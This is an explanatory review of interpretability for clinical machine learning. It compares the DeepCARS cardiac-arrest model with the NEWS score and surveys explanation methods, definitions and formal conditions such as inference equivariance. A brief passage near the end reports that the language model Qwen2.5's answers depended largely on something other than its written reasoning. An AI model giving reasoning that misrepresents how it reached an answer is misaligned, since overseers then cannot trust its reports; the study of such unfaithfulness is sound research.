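# Defining interpretability and finding out which explanations clinicians need from machine learning

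## Clinical prediction models and the kinds of explanation on offer

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition now (a diagnostic model) or that some event will happen later (a prognostic model). *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a set of rules for reporting such models, calls the facts "predictors" and the condition or event the "outcome". Clinicians use the estimates mainly to decide whom to test, monitor or treat. Researchers publish thousands of new models a year. Software that shows clinicians predictions or recommendations about a patient is called clinical decision support.

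Many of the older models are equations or points tables that fit on a page. In machine learning, an algorithm works out the link between predictors and outcome from the records of past patients, and that link can be very complicated. Collins and colleagues note that the result is typically not a simple equation, and that sometimes even the list of predictors is unclear. These difficulties have led to interest in interpretability, which is roughly the extent to which a particular user can understand a model well enough for a particular purpose. Researchers disagree about any more exact definition. An explanation is information for the user about why a model produced an output or when to rely on it.

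### One patient and two scores

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports average patient values from 2,906 admissions to a Korean hospital in which a system called DeepCARS raised an alert. A hypothetical patient with these average values would be a 74-year-old on a general ward with a pulse of 115 beats a minute, a respiratory rate of 22 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 125 and a temperature of 36.9 °C.

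DeepCARS is a neural network from the company VUNO that estimates the risk of cardiac arrest within the next 24 hours. It uses the four vital signs above, the time of each measurement and the patient's age to produce a score from 0 to 100. The hospital set the alert threshold at 95. The average score at the first alert was 96, so this example assumes that the patient also scores 96.

That number is easy to misread as a 96% chance of some event. Of the 2,906 admissions with an alert, 46 (1.58%) had a later cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 0.07% of admissions without an alert. Staff reassessed or treated about half of the alerted patients within a day, so the arrest rate might have been higher without any response, but it would still have been far below 96%.

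Hospitals have an older tool for the same job. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) publishes the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand. If the patient is alert and has normal oxygen levels without extra oxygen, the sum looks like this:

| Measurement | Patient's value | NEWS points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 2 |
| Pulse | 115 a minute | 2 |
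| Systolic blood pressure | 125 | 0 |
| Temperature | 36.9 °C | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation, on room air | 97% | 0 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Total | | 4 |

A NEWS total of 5 should trigger an urgent review, while a patient with a total of 4 stays under the care of the ward's own staff. This patient scores 4, so NEWS does not raise an alert, but DeepCARS does. A doctor can see from the table that fast breathing and a fast pulse each added two points to the NEWS total.

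The 96 also comes from a calculation, which anyone with the network's stored numbers could in principle write out. A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the products together, applies a simple rule (a common one turns negative totals into zero) and passes the result to the next layer. Even a small network with five inputs and two layers of a hundred units has 10,801 stored numbers. A reader could work through all of them and arrive at the right score, but would learn only intermediate values, such as 0.82 for the 37th unit of the second layer, and that unit corresponds to nothing in medicine. For this reason, *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* (Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar, 2023) does not treat a neural network as interpretable just because its computation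 can be written out.

People call such a model a black box. In *Black box medicine and transparency*, Ordish and Hall (2020) point out that the term covers two problems. A company may keep an understandable model secret, or a model may be open to inspection but too hard to understand. They add that one observer may understand a model that another cannot.

Hospitals accept black-box models because they can be more accurate. *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared DeepCARS with NEWS on 55,083 patients in four hospitals. Given one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, DeepCARS gave the higher score to the patient who deteriorated about 87% of the time, and NEWS about 77%. At equal sensitivity, DeepCARS raised fewer than a third as many alarms as NEWS. The lead author works for VUNO,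 which is a reason for some caution, though the study collected its data prospectively.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

NEWS is an inherently interpretable model, meaning that it is designed for its users to read directly. A committee set its points using hospital data and clinical opinion, but a learning algorithm can produce the same kind of table. DeepCARS was not designed to be understood, so the only option is a post hoc explanation, which a second piece of software computes after the model is trained.

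Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that medicine should stop using post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. She reasons that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be an understandable model with the same outputs, so nobody would need the black box. Any explanation simple enough to be useful must therefore be wrong in some cases. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from much the same premise, that a simple model is its own best explanation and a complex one cannot be. They conclude instead that complex models need good approximations to explain them.

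An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes, and its plausibility is how convincing a person finds it. A doctor reading the explanation on a screen can judge its plausibility directly but usually has no way to judge its faithfulness.

The main disagreement is over how much accuracy readable models lose. Rudin holds that for tables of meaningful measurements, such as vital signs, they often lose no significant accuracy. Imrie and colleagues answer that black boxes have become standard for images and text, and that a model with a readable form can still be too complicated for the people who need to read it. The comparison between DeepCARS and NEWS is only weak evidence against Rudin, because the two use different inputs and Cho and colleagues did not train a simple model on the network's data for comparison.

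### Five kinds of post hoc explanation

Imrie and colleagues sort post hoc methods into five kinds. The outputs below for the imaginary patient are made up.

Feature-based explanations are the most common. They give each input, or "feature", a number called a feature attribution, which measures how much it contributed to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that and the patient's prediction among the features. If the average score is 35 and the patient's is 96, SHAP might add 27 points for breathing rate, 24 for pulse and 12 for age, and subtract one each for blood pressure and temperature. A feature's contribution can depend on which features the model already has, so SHAP uses a formula from game theory to average it over every possible order of adding them.

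Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduce the LIME method in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain a model's prediction for a single case, LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs them through the model, gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a short weighted sum to the results. In their example, a model has labelled a patient with flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the label, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. They concede that if the model behaves erratically even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that represents it faithfully.

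For an image, the features are pixels or patches, and software usually overlays the attributions on the picture as a heat map, also known as a saliency map. If another network found pneumonia on this patient's chest X-ray, the map might highlight the lower right lung. Rudin objects that such a map shows where the network found its evidence but not how it used that evidence. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog, the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

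A weakness of feature-based methods is that they score inputs one at a time. A pulse of 115 may count for much more when a patient is taking 22 breaths a minute than when they are taking 14, and a list of separate contributions does not show that.

Example-based explanations show the past patients that the model treats as most similar to the current one. For the 96, the screen might show three earlier patients, two of whom went to intensive care within a day. Doctors often reason from remembered cases, and a hospital can draw the examples from its own patients. But the examples alone do not show why the model treats two patients as similar, and a doctor may assume they are clinically alike when the model has matched them on age and time of day.

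Concept-based explanations use properties the user can name, such as "sepsis" or "bone spur". A clinician collects examples of patients with and without sepsis. The software records the network's internal numbers for both groups and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the network distinguishes something like sepsis internally, even though no one entered sepsis as an input, and the software can report that the classifier places a particular patient in the sepsis group. It generally cannot report how much that mattered to the score, and the clinician has to think of the concept first.

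Model-based explanations replace the black box with a simpler stand-in, such as a set of rules or an equation. Here the rule might be to alert if the patient is over 70, breathes more than 20 times a minute and has a pulse above 110. Imrie and colleagues cite a case in which researchers reduced a model with 115 variables to rules that use three. The weakness Rudin stresses most is that a stand-in that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the doctor cannot tell which group this patient is in.

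Counterfactual explanations describe a changed version of the case that would have received a different prediction. For example, if the pulse had been 104 and everything else the same, the score would have been 93 and there would have been no alert. These explanations are easy to understand, and software can produce them just by querying the model. But the same case can have several counterfactuals. A breathing rate of 19 might also have prevented the alert, and a doctor who sees only the counterfactual about the pulse could conclude that breathing did not matter. Counterfactuals also describe how the model behaves rather than how the body does. A drug that slows the pulse would lower the score whether or not it made a cardiac arrest less likely.

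Medicine has mostly adopted feature-based explanations. Imrie and colleagues think the other four kinds should be used more, and they match all five to questions that developers, researchers, regulators, clinicians and patients might ask. They present these questions as representative but do not report a survey to support this.

### "The doctor just won't accept that!"

*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017), a short essay for a machine learning symposium, criticizes that habit of supplying the clinician's questions. It opens with a speech by an imaginary researcher who works with doctors. The researcher says that the model gets the right answer, but the doctor won't accept a cancer diagnosis from a neural network, so the field needs interpretable models. Lipton invented the speech, which includes no words from the doctor, as a typical example of what people in the field were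 saying.

Lipton considers the unease behind the demand for interpretability well founded, and quickly dismisses the reply that humans cannot explain their decisions either. But nobody can tell what would satisfy the demand. Some papers call a model interpretable because it is simple. Others mean that each number in it has an intuitive meaning, that its output moves in only one direction as an input rises, or that a post hoc method can explain it. Often papers give no definition and show an appealing picture instead.

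Even NEWS meets only some of these standards. It is simple and its points have plain meanings, but the points don't move in one direction as a measurement rises. A breathing rate of 8 a minute earns three points, 15 earns none and 25 earns three again. Whether that makes NEWS less interpretable depends on what the reader means by the word.

Lipton wrote that "few have bothered to ask" what doctors want. He proposed that researchers find out what different users refuse to accept, what they want instead, and whether that is reasonable and feasible. Users may want something that no interpretation method can provide. For example, borrowers might want proof that lending software understands what a loan is, but a model trained to predict defaults has no such understanding.

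The essay is one researcher's impression and contains no data, but later work broadly supports it. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database for papers on explainable AI. They found 18,254 and could confirm that 128 of them (0.7%) had tested their explanations on people. That figure is probably too low. They checked only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts used phrases such as "user evaluation", and an earlier survey they cite found tests with users in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences. Still, one in five is not many for a field whose claims are about human understanding, and some of the tests were weak. Many used students as subjects, and some simply asked people whether the output was explainable.

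There is also a little evidence that people guess wrongly what doctors want. In an experiment from *What is Interpretable?* (2018), doctors and computer scientists rated several kinds of evidence about a neural network. Doctors found simple linear approximations of the network, a family that includes LIME, the least useful. The computer scientists had expected these to raise doctors' confidence far more than they did. The paper acknowledges that the finding needed confirmation with more data.

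The vocabulary has remained unsettled since 2017. Park and colleagues remark that clinicians often find Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, unhelpful. They then use "explainability" differently, to mean a breakdown of how DeepCARS performed in different illnesses and which treatments followed its alerts. A hospital might well want that information, but it does not explain why this patient scored 96.

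### Definition, consultation and design

Lipton's complaint leaves three tasks: define interpretability precisely enough that a model could fail to meet the definition, find out from clinicians what they need explained, and build models that meet that need. Each task depends partly on the others, so they can't simply be done in that order.

A definition of interpretability has to specify a user and a purpose, and only the users can say what those are. A night nurse deciding whether to wake a doctor and a committee deciding whether to buy DeepCARS could reasonably want different things from it.

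Consulting clinicians, which researchers call elicitation, goes badly without a definition of interpretability. Most clinicians will say yes if asked "do you want an interpretable model?", but researchers won't learn what explanations those clinicians need. A useful answer is an explanation requirement, which states what the system must explain, to whom, in what situation and for what purpose. For example, when an alert appears at night, the nurse must be able to see which measurement pushed the score past 95, so that they can repeat that measurement before calling the team.

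A designer can work with a requirement like that, and can test the result by showing nurses ten alerts and counting how often they pick the right measurement. But the requirement may not fit the model. If the network's alerts depend on pulse and breathing in combination, there may be no single measurement to point to, and the designer must then choose a different model or talk to the nurses again. That conversation usually goes better when the nurses can see a working version, because people find it hard to ask for a kind of explanation they have never seen.

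## Definitions of interpretability that name a user and a purpose

Most verbal definitions of interpretability mention a person who understands something. They differ in what that person must understand and in whether anyone could check that understanding.

### Understanding the cause of a decision

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of ...". Miller credits this definition to a survey by Biran and Cotton, but the survey, as quoted in *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), calls a system interpretable if a human can understand its operations, either through "introspection" or through an explanation. Miller's definition applies to single decisions and allows for degrees of understanding. A doctor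 might understand why DeepCARS gave one patient a 96 without understanding how the network operates in general.

Miller also separates explanations from justifications, which give reasons a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it. Suppose a model raises an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) because a nurse has just ordered a blood culture, a test staff order when they already suspect an infection. The software could justify the alert by citing the patient's fever and low blood pressure. A doctor might find that convincing without learning what caused the alert.

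Neither wording includes a test of understanding. People who say they understand a model may be wrong, so a researcher has to decide what someone who understands it should be able to do.

### Predicting the model's output

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, define interpretability by a task rather than by understanding. They call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results", so a researcher can measure the user's accuracy and time. Their method summarizes a large set of images by picking typical examples and some untypical ones. In a pilot study, three people answered 21 questions each, assigning a new image to one of two groups with the help of all the images, the typical ones, the typical and untypical ones together, or a random sample. With so few participants, the pilot is more useful as an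 illustration of the definition than as evidence about which display works best.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a task called forward simulation, in which a person sees a case and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a related task, counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what would need to change to produce a different one. A nurse with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) table could do both almost perfectly.

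*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) raises the problem that the definition leaves open whether the user may use tools. If tools are allowed, the user can run an identical copy of the network, and every network becomes perfectly interpretable. If they aren't, most of modern science is uninterpretable, because little of it can be done without instruments. The definition works for images only because everyone assumes that the tool is human eyesight. For a hospital ward, the obvious fix is to state what the user has available, such as the observation chart and one minute. Other researchers have turned the idea that model and user should reach the same answer into a mathematical condition called inference equivariance.

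### Several properties under one word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which of the word's meanings they intend. Apart from post hoc explanations, he describes three kinds of transparency:

- Simulatability: a person can work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, stored number and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
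- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

A model can have some of these properties without the others. A weighted sum of 5,000 clearly labelled test results is decomposable, and its training is well understood, but nobody could work through the calculation at the bedside. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks.

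Decomposability can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A positive weight may look easy to interpret, but a reader who took it to mean that the vaccine causes flu would be wrong.

Doctors have none of the three kinds of transparency. They explain their decisions afterwards, in words, and Lipton points out that the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision.

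### What people need interpretability for

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability loosely, as the ability to explain something or present it "in understandable terms to a human". They are more specific about when it is needed. Software that sorts post by postal code does not need to be interpretable, because its mistakes matter little. Aircraft collision avoidance systems don't either, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the systems in practice.

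They argue that the need for interpretability arises when nobody has written down the whole goal. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as when a model learned from too few patients and a statistician can estimate the resulting error. If a clinical system is designed only to control cholesterol, without accounting for whether patients will keep taking their pills, no error estimate will reveal the omission. A doctor who can see what the system takes into account may notice it.

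Doshi-Velez and Kim then describe three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and researchers compare the explanations with ones written by human colleagues. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, such as forward simulation, which laypeople can do at lower cost. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a stand-in, such as the number of rules in a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model. Suh and colleagues found few papers that tested explanations on people, so researchers have probably used many stand-ins without that support.

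In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) see the purpose as learning about the world. They define interpretable machine learning as using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data, and they judge the result by three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevance is whether the result gives a particular audience insight into its chosen problem.

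In the made-up SHAP explanation, the pulse added 24 points to a patient's score. This could mislead the nurse because the network handles fast pulses incorrectly, or because SHAP misdescribes the network. Even when both are correct, the explanation is irrelevant if the nurse wanted to know which measurement to repeat. Researchers can check predictive accuracy on stored patient records, but they need the nurse to find out whether the explanation is relevant.

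### Templates from requirements engineering

In 2019 Köhl and colleagues proposed a template for explainability in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system must do and writes it down. In their template, a system S must be explainable for a group G, in a context C, with respect to an aspect Y of an explanandum X, the thing that needs explaining. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that predicts cerebral palsy, quotes this template and a later rival to it.

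Chazette and colleagues objected that this leaves open what exactly the system has to explain. In their replacement, a system S is explainable to an addressee A, with respect to an aspect X and in a context C, if and only if some explainer E can give A information I that enables A to understand X. For a sepsis alert, the blanks might look like this:

| Part of Chazette's template | Entry for a sepsis alert |
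|---|---|
| System (S) | The software that raises sepsis alerts on a general ward |
| Aspect (X) | Why the alert came now and not at the previous set of observations |
| Addressee (A) | The nurse looking after the patient |
| Context (C) | A night shift, with about a minute to decide whether to call a doctor |
| Explainer (E) | The alert screen |
| Information (I) | The two measurements that raised the score most since the previous set, with old and new values |

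The aspect is a comparison because, according to Miller, people usually ask why something happened instead of something else they expected. Explaining why this patient scored higher than the patient in the next bed would not answer the nurse's question.

Köhl's template states a demand, while Chazette's also states a condition for meeting it, so a system can fail to meet it. But the condition depends on the word "understand", so someone still has to choose a test of understanding. The condition also allows the explainer to be a person, so a network that no nurse can read would count as explainable if a data scientist could explain it over the phone, though the data scientist probably wouldn't be available in the middle of the night.

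Neither template has a blank for the purpose, and nor does the simplified version by Balasubramaniam and colleagues, which covers who explains what to whom, and in what kind of situation. This gap is serious because projects can need interpretability for different purposes. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance for safety-critical systems, Ward notes that one project may need to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another cannot permit any accident and needs to predict what the model will do. The sepsis table therefore needs another row for what the nurse will do with the answer.

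A job title such as "nurse" describes a user only roughly. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, classify users by what they know and what they want instead. They distinguish formal, instrumental and personal knowledge, which correspond roughly to study, practical use and lived experience. A person can have each kind of knowledge about machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider setting. They describe users' needs separately, from broad goals down to specific tasks. A nurse with a statistics degree and a nurse who has used the alert system for five years may need different screens, even if both want to know whether to call the doctor.

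### An experiment with apartment prices

These definitions suggest that a simple model with visible workings should help people predict its output, rely on it sensibly and notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested all three in four randomized experiments. The 3,800 participants were laypeople who estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

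The model was a weighted sum of two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, for some participants and of eight features for others. Half of each group saw the weights. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions matched on almost every apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

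The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practicing on ten apartments, those with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The simulation error is |*m* − *g*|, where *m* is the model's prediction and *g* is the person's guess at it. The deviation is |*m* − *p*|, where *p* is the person's own price estimate, and a smaller deviation means the person followed the model more closely.

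People who saw the two-feature model with its weights had a lower simulation error than the other groups (p < 0.001). But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights (p = 0.5). On ordinary apartments, people would have done better by copying the model. The researchers chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in deviation, so they could have missed a smaller one.

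The last two apartments tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see that weight on the screen corrected the price less than those who could not (p = 0.003).

A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model's output than every other group, including those who saw no weights.

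Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload made people worse at correcting the model when they could see its weights. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than people who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no note, but made almost no difference when there was one.

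It is unclear how far this carries over to hospitals. The participants received a flat fee and had nothing at stake, and the finding about mistakes comes from only two unusual apartments. An experienced doctor might notice an unusual patient much more readily than a layperson notices that an apartment has too many bathrooms, but doctors on a busy ward have plenty of other information to distract them. The result shows that success at forward simulation is not good evidence that people will catch a model's errors, so a hospital that wants nurses to catch errors has to test that directly.

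### Whether interpretability belongs to the model or to its users

One objection to all these definitions is that they make interpretability a fact about people. Under them, a model becomes more interpretable when a hospital trains its nurses, even though the model hasn't changed.

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call interpretability primarily a feature of a model's form, though they also call it a "user-defined" concept. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is equally interpretable whatever value its constant has. They compare interpretability to the length of the shortest description of a model. A developer could, in principle, assess that length without recruiting anyone.

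*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) defines the degree of interpretability relative to a given person, called the judge, and acknowledges that this makes it subjective. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry practitioners, criticizes definitions based on fixed measurements of one person using a model. The practitioners described interpretability as something people in an organization keep negotiating.

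The objection is right that interpretability depends on people, but interpretability also depends on the model. If the same nurses, with the same training and the same one-minute limit, can predict the output of NEWS but not of DeepCARS, the difference is due to the models. The apartment experiments count against a definition based on form alone, since the same weighted sum was easier or harder to predict depending on what the screen showed.

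Because these definitions depend on people, a result from intensive care doctors in Seoul may not hold for ward nurses in Leeds, and each new group may need a new test. Developers can't run a study after every change to a model, so they will keep using stand-in measures such as the number of features. That seems reasonable as long as someone has checked the measure with similar users and for the same purpose.

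### Whether to pursue the purposes directly

A more damaging objection is that people want interpretability only as a means to trust, safety or discovery, and perhaps they should work on those directly. Lipton observes that if trust just means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model should be trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that once fairness and privacy had formal definitions, research on them flourished with no need for interpretability. *Against Interpretability*, which Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) summarize in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, argues that the term is too imprecise to identify the problems people use it to raise.

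The objection is mostly right about trust. Cho and colleagues measured how often DeepCARS raises alarms without explaining any of them, and a hospital can repeat the measurement on its own patients. Making trust the goal of an explanation is also risky. Miller notes that someone who wants to be trusted may do better with a convincing explanation than with the true one. Lipton worries that transparent models built to win over doctors could set back the longer-term aim of improving health care if those models predict less well.

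Discovery is the opposite case, because a scientist who wants to learn something new from a model cannot specify it in advance as a separate target.

Safety is harder to establish. Lipton cites a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often in the training data, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given them less treatment. Accuracy tests on the same kind of data would not have exposed the problem, and nobody could have written a specific test for it without first thinking of it. Reading the model is one way to find problems that nobody has thought of.

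This reply assumes that readers notice what they are shown, and in the apartment experiments many did not. The note about unusual apartments helped, but it is a direct safety measure and explains nothing about the model. A hospital could run the same comparison on sepsis alerts by showing one group of nurses an explanation and another group only a warning that the patient is unlike those the model learned from, then counting the wrong alerts each group catches.

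## Mathematical definitions based on agreement between model and user

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo called a method interpretable if a user can predict its results. Other researchers have expressed this idea mathematically, hoping to let developers check whether a model is interpretable or build one that is guaranteed to be. Much of this work comes from a group led by Pietro Barbiero of IBM Research.

### Two routes to the same answer

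In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call their condition inference equivariance. It involves a model *m* that turns a case's inputs into an output, and a user's inference *h* that turns a description of the same case into an answer. The model and user may work in different terms, so a translation τ converts the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms.

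There are now two ways to get an answer that the user can read. Someone can run the model and translate its output, or translate the inputs and let the user work out the answer. The model is interpretable to that user if both routes give the same answer for every possible case *x*:

τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*))

Mathematicians draw the two routes as a square of arrows and say that the diagram commutes when both routes give the same result. The idea comes partly from logic, where Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson (1953) called one theory interpretable in another if some translation turns every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second.

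Suppose a sepsis model receives the inputs 1, 0, 1 and outputs 1. The inputs might translate to "fever, normal breathing, low blood pressure" and the output to "call a doctor". If a clinician who hears the description of the inputs also says "call a doctor", the model and the clinician agree for this patient.

The translation can be wrong. The model may store a 1 for any systolic blood pressure below 100, while the clinician calls blood pressure low only when it is below 90. Translating the 1 as "low blood pressure" would then misdescribe a patient with a reading of 95. Barbiero and colleagues call a translation sound if every case that fits the model's term also fits the user's corresponding term.

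### An example with eight rows

In this invented example, three yes/no signs define eight kinds of patient. The clinician would call a doctor for any patient with at least two of the signs. The model raises an alert for those patients and also for patients whose only sign is low blood pressure.

| Fever | Fast breathing | Low blood pressure | Model | Clinician | Patients per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
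| No | No | No | Wait | Wait | 600 |
| Yes | No | No | Wait | Wait | 150 |
| No | Yes | No | Wait | Wait | 100 |
| No | No | Yes | **Call** | **Wait** | 40 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Call | Call | 60 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Call | Call | 15 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Call | Call | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Call | Call | 15 |

The model and clinician agree on seven of the eight rows (87.5%) but on 960 of the 1,000 patients (96%), because some rows are much more common than others. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so they would call this model partially interpretable, but they do not say whether to count rows or patients.

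The 96% agreement looks high because most of the patients have no signs at all. The model raises an alert for 150 patients, and the clinician agrees with 110 of those alerts, or 73%. The 73% matters more to a nurse who has to respond to the alerts. Agreement also depends on the ward: if 200 patients in every 1,000 had low blood pressure and nothing else, the same model and clinician would agree on only 80% of patients.

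### Why checking every row fails

Each extra yes/no sign doubles the number of rows. Thirty signs give 2³⁰ rows, or about 1.07 billion. A clinician who judged one row a second without a break would need 34 years to judge them all.

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate the problem with an image of 100 black or white pixels, and wrongly say that its table would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, while the usual estimate for the number of atoms is around 10⁸⁰. An image would need 266 such pixels to exceed that. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group, repeats the comparison. Their conclusion still holds, because nobody can check 10³⁰ rows either.

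A hospital may not need to check every row. If a clinician and a model agree on all 300 patients picked at random, the hospital can be 95% confident that they would disagree on fewer than 1% of similar patients. But a random sample contains few patients with rare combinations of signs, and the model may behave strangely on those patients in particular. Barbiero and colleagues want a guarantee that covers cases nobody has seen, so they look for a way to shrink the table.

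### Checking a few concepts instead

Suppose the thirty signs affect the model's output only through five concepts: infection, and failure of the lungs, circulation, kidneys or brain. Five yes/no concepts give 32 rows, which a clinician could go through in a few minutes. Theorem 1 of *Foundations of Interpretable Models* states when this shortcut is legitimate:

- There are fewer concepts than inputs.
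- The concepts keep practically all the information that the inputs contain about the output.
- Once the concepts are known, no other input gives any further information about the output.
- The translation is sound for every concept and for the output.

With *K* yes/no concepts, the check then takes at most 2ᴷ steps.

These conditions are hard to meet. DeepCARS, the cardiac arrest model, uses the time of each measurement. If a sepsis model also used measurement times, and they affected its output in a way the five concepts do not capture, the third condition would fail and the 32 rows would not describe the model.

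The theorem's claim that the check cannot be shortened without meeting these conditions is too strong, because the proof assumes that model and user can only be compared by going through a table. If both are known to add up fixed points for each sign, comparing the thirty point values and the starting value checks all 1.07 billion rows in 31 steps. This requires no concepts, so a simple mathematical form can also shorten the check, as a short list of concepts does.

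A larger problem is that the 32 rows test only what the model does with its concepts. Someone also has to check that the model detects kidney failure in the same patients as the clinician does, and detecting it may depend on all thirty signs. The theorem covers this by assuming a sound translation. In practice a developer would test that assumption on a sample of labelled patients, so the guarantee is again only statistical.

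A model can give correct outputs even when its concepts are wrong. Suppose a model refers patients to a chest specialist if it finds fluid around either lung, but has the labels "left" and "right" swapped. Every referral would be correct, but a doctor who relied on the label to decide which side to drain would drain the wrong one. Barbiero and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. The developer cannot detect it from outputs alone and needs separate labels for the concepts.

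### The Standard Interpretable Model

In the later paper, Barbiero and colleagues conclude that being able to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)" for interpretability, because a user who can make that prediction may still not understand how the model works inside. They add conditions in the form of symmetries, which are changes that leave some property the same. For example, turning a circle doesn't change its shape.

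In June 2026 the group published a fuller theory. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, begin with a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary, a way to judge how strongly each word applies to a case, and limited time or reasoning capacity. A model is interpretable to this user if it meets three premises, each with its own symmetry:

| Premise | Symmetry |
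|---|---|
| Model and user share the meaning of each concept | A change that raises the user's score for a concept also raises the model's score for it |
| The concepts fix the output | A change that leaves all the concept scores the same leaves the output the same |
| The model combines concepts in a way the user can reason about | Certain transformations, chosen to suit the user, leave the model's formula the same |

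**Shared concepts.** If *z* is a case, *c* is the model's score for a concept, and *g* is a change that raises the user's score for that concept, the symmetry requires *c*(*g*·*z*) > *c*(*z*), by any amount. For example, if a radiologist thinks that one X-ray shows a larger bone spur than another, the model must give the first a higher score, but it may use any scale.

The group tested this on three vision-language models, which handle both images and text, using copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red. All three clearly misordered the images. The group asked two of the models which image in a pair was redder, and their answers could change when the images swapped places. One of these two had the right information internally, because the researchers recovered a perfect ranking by matching each image to the nearest in a graded series of reference images. The test was small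 and covered only one colour, but researchers use such models to label concepts cheaply, and a developer who did that for bone spurs would need to check the labels.

**Output fixed by the concepts.** If *f* is the model's output, the symmetry requires *f*(*g*·*z*) = *f*(*z*) for any change *g* that leaves every concept score unchanged. For example, moving the hospital's stamp to another corner of an X-ray should not affect any medical concept, so it should not affect the diagnosis. The researchers used the same condition to test the reasoning that the language model Qwen2.5 writes out with its answers. On a scale from 0 (no violation) to 1 (the greatest possible violation), Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8, so its answers depended largely on something other than the written reasoning.

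**Manageable combinations.** The last symmetry describes the formulas a user can handle by the transformations that do not alter them. For a user who thinks in straight lines, the test is whether the value in the middle equals the average of the values on either side:

*f*(*c*) = ½[*f*(*c* + δ) + *f*(*c* − δ)]

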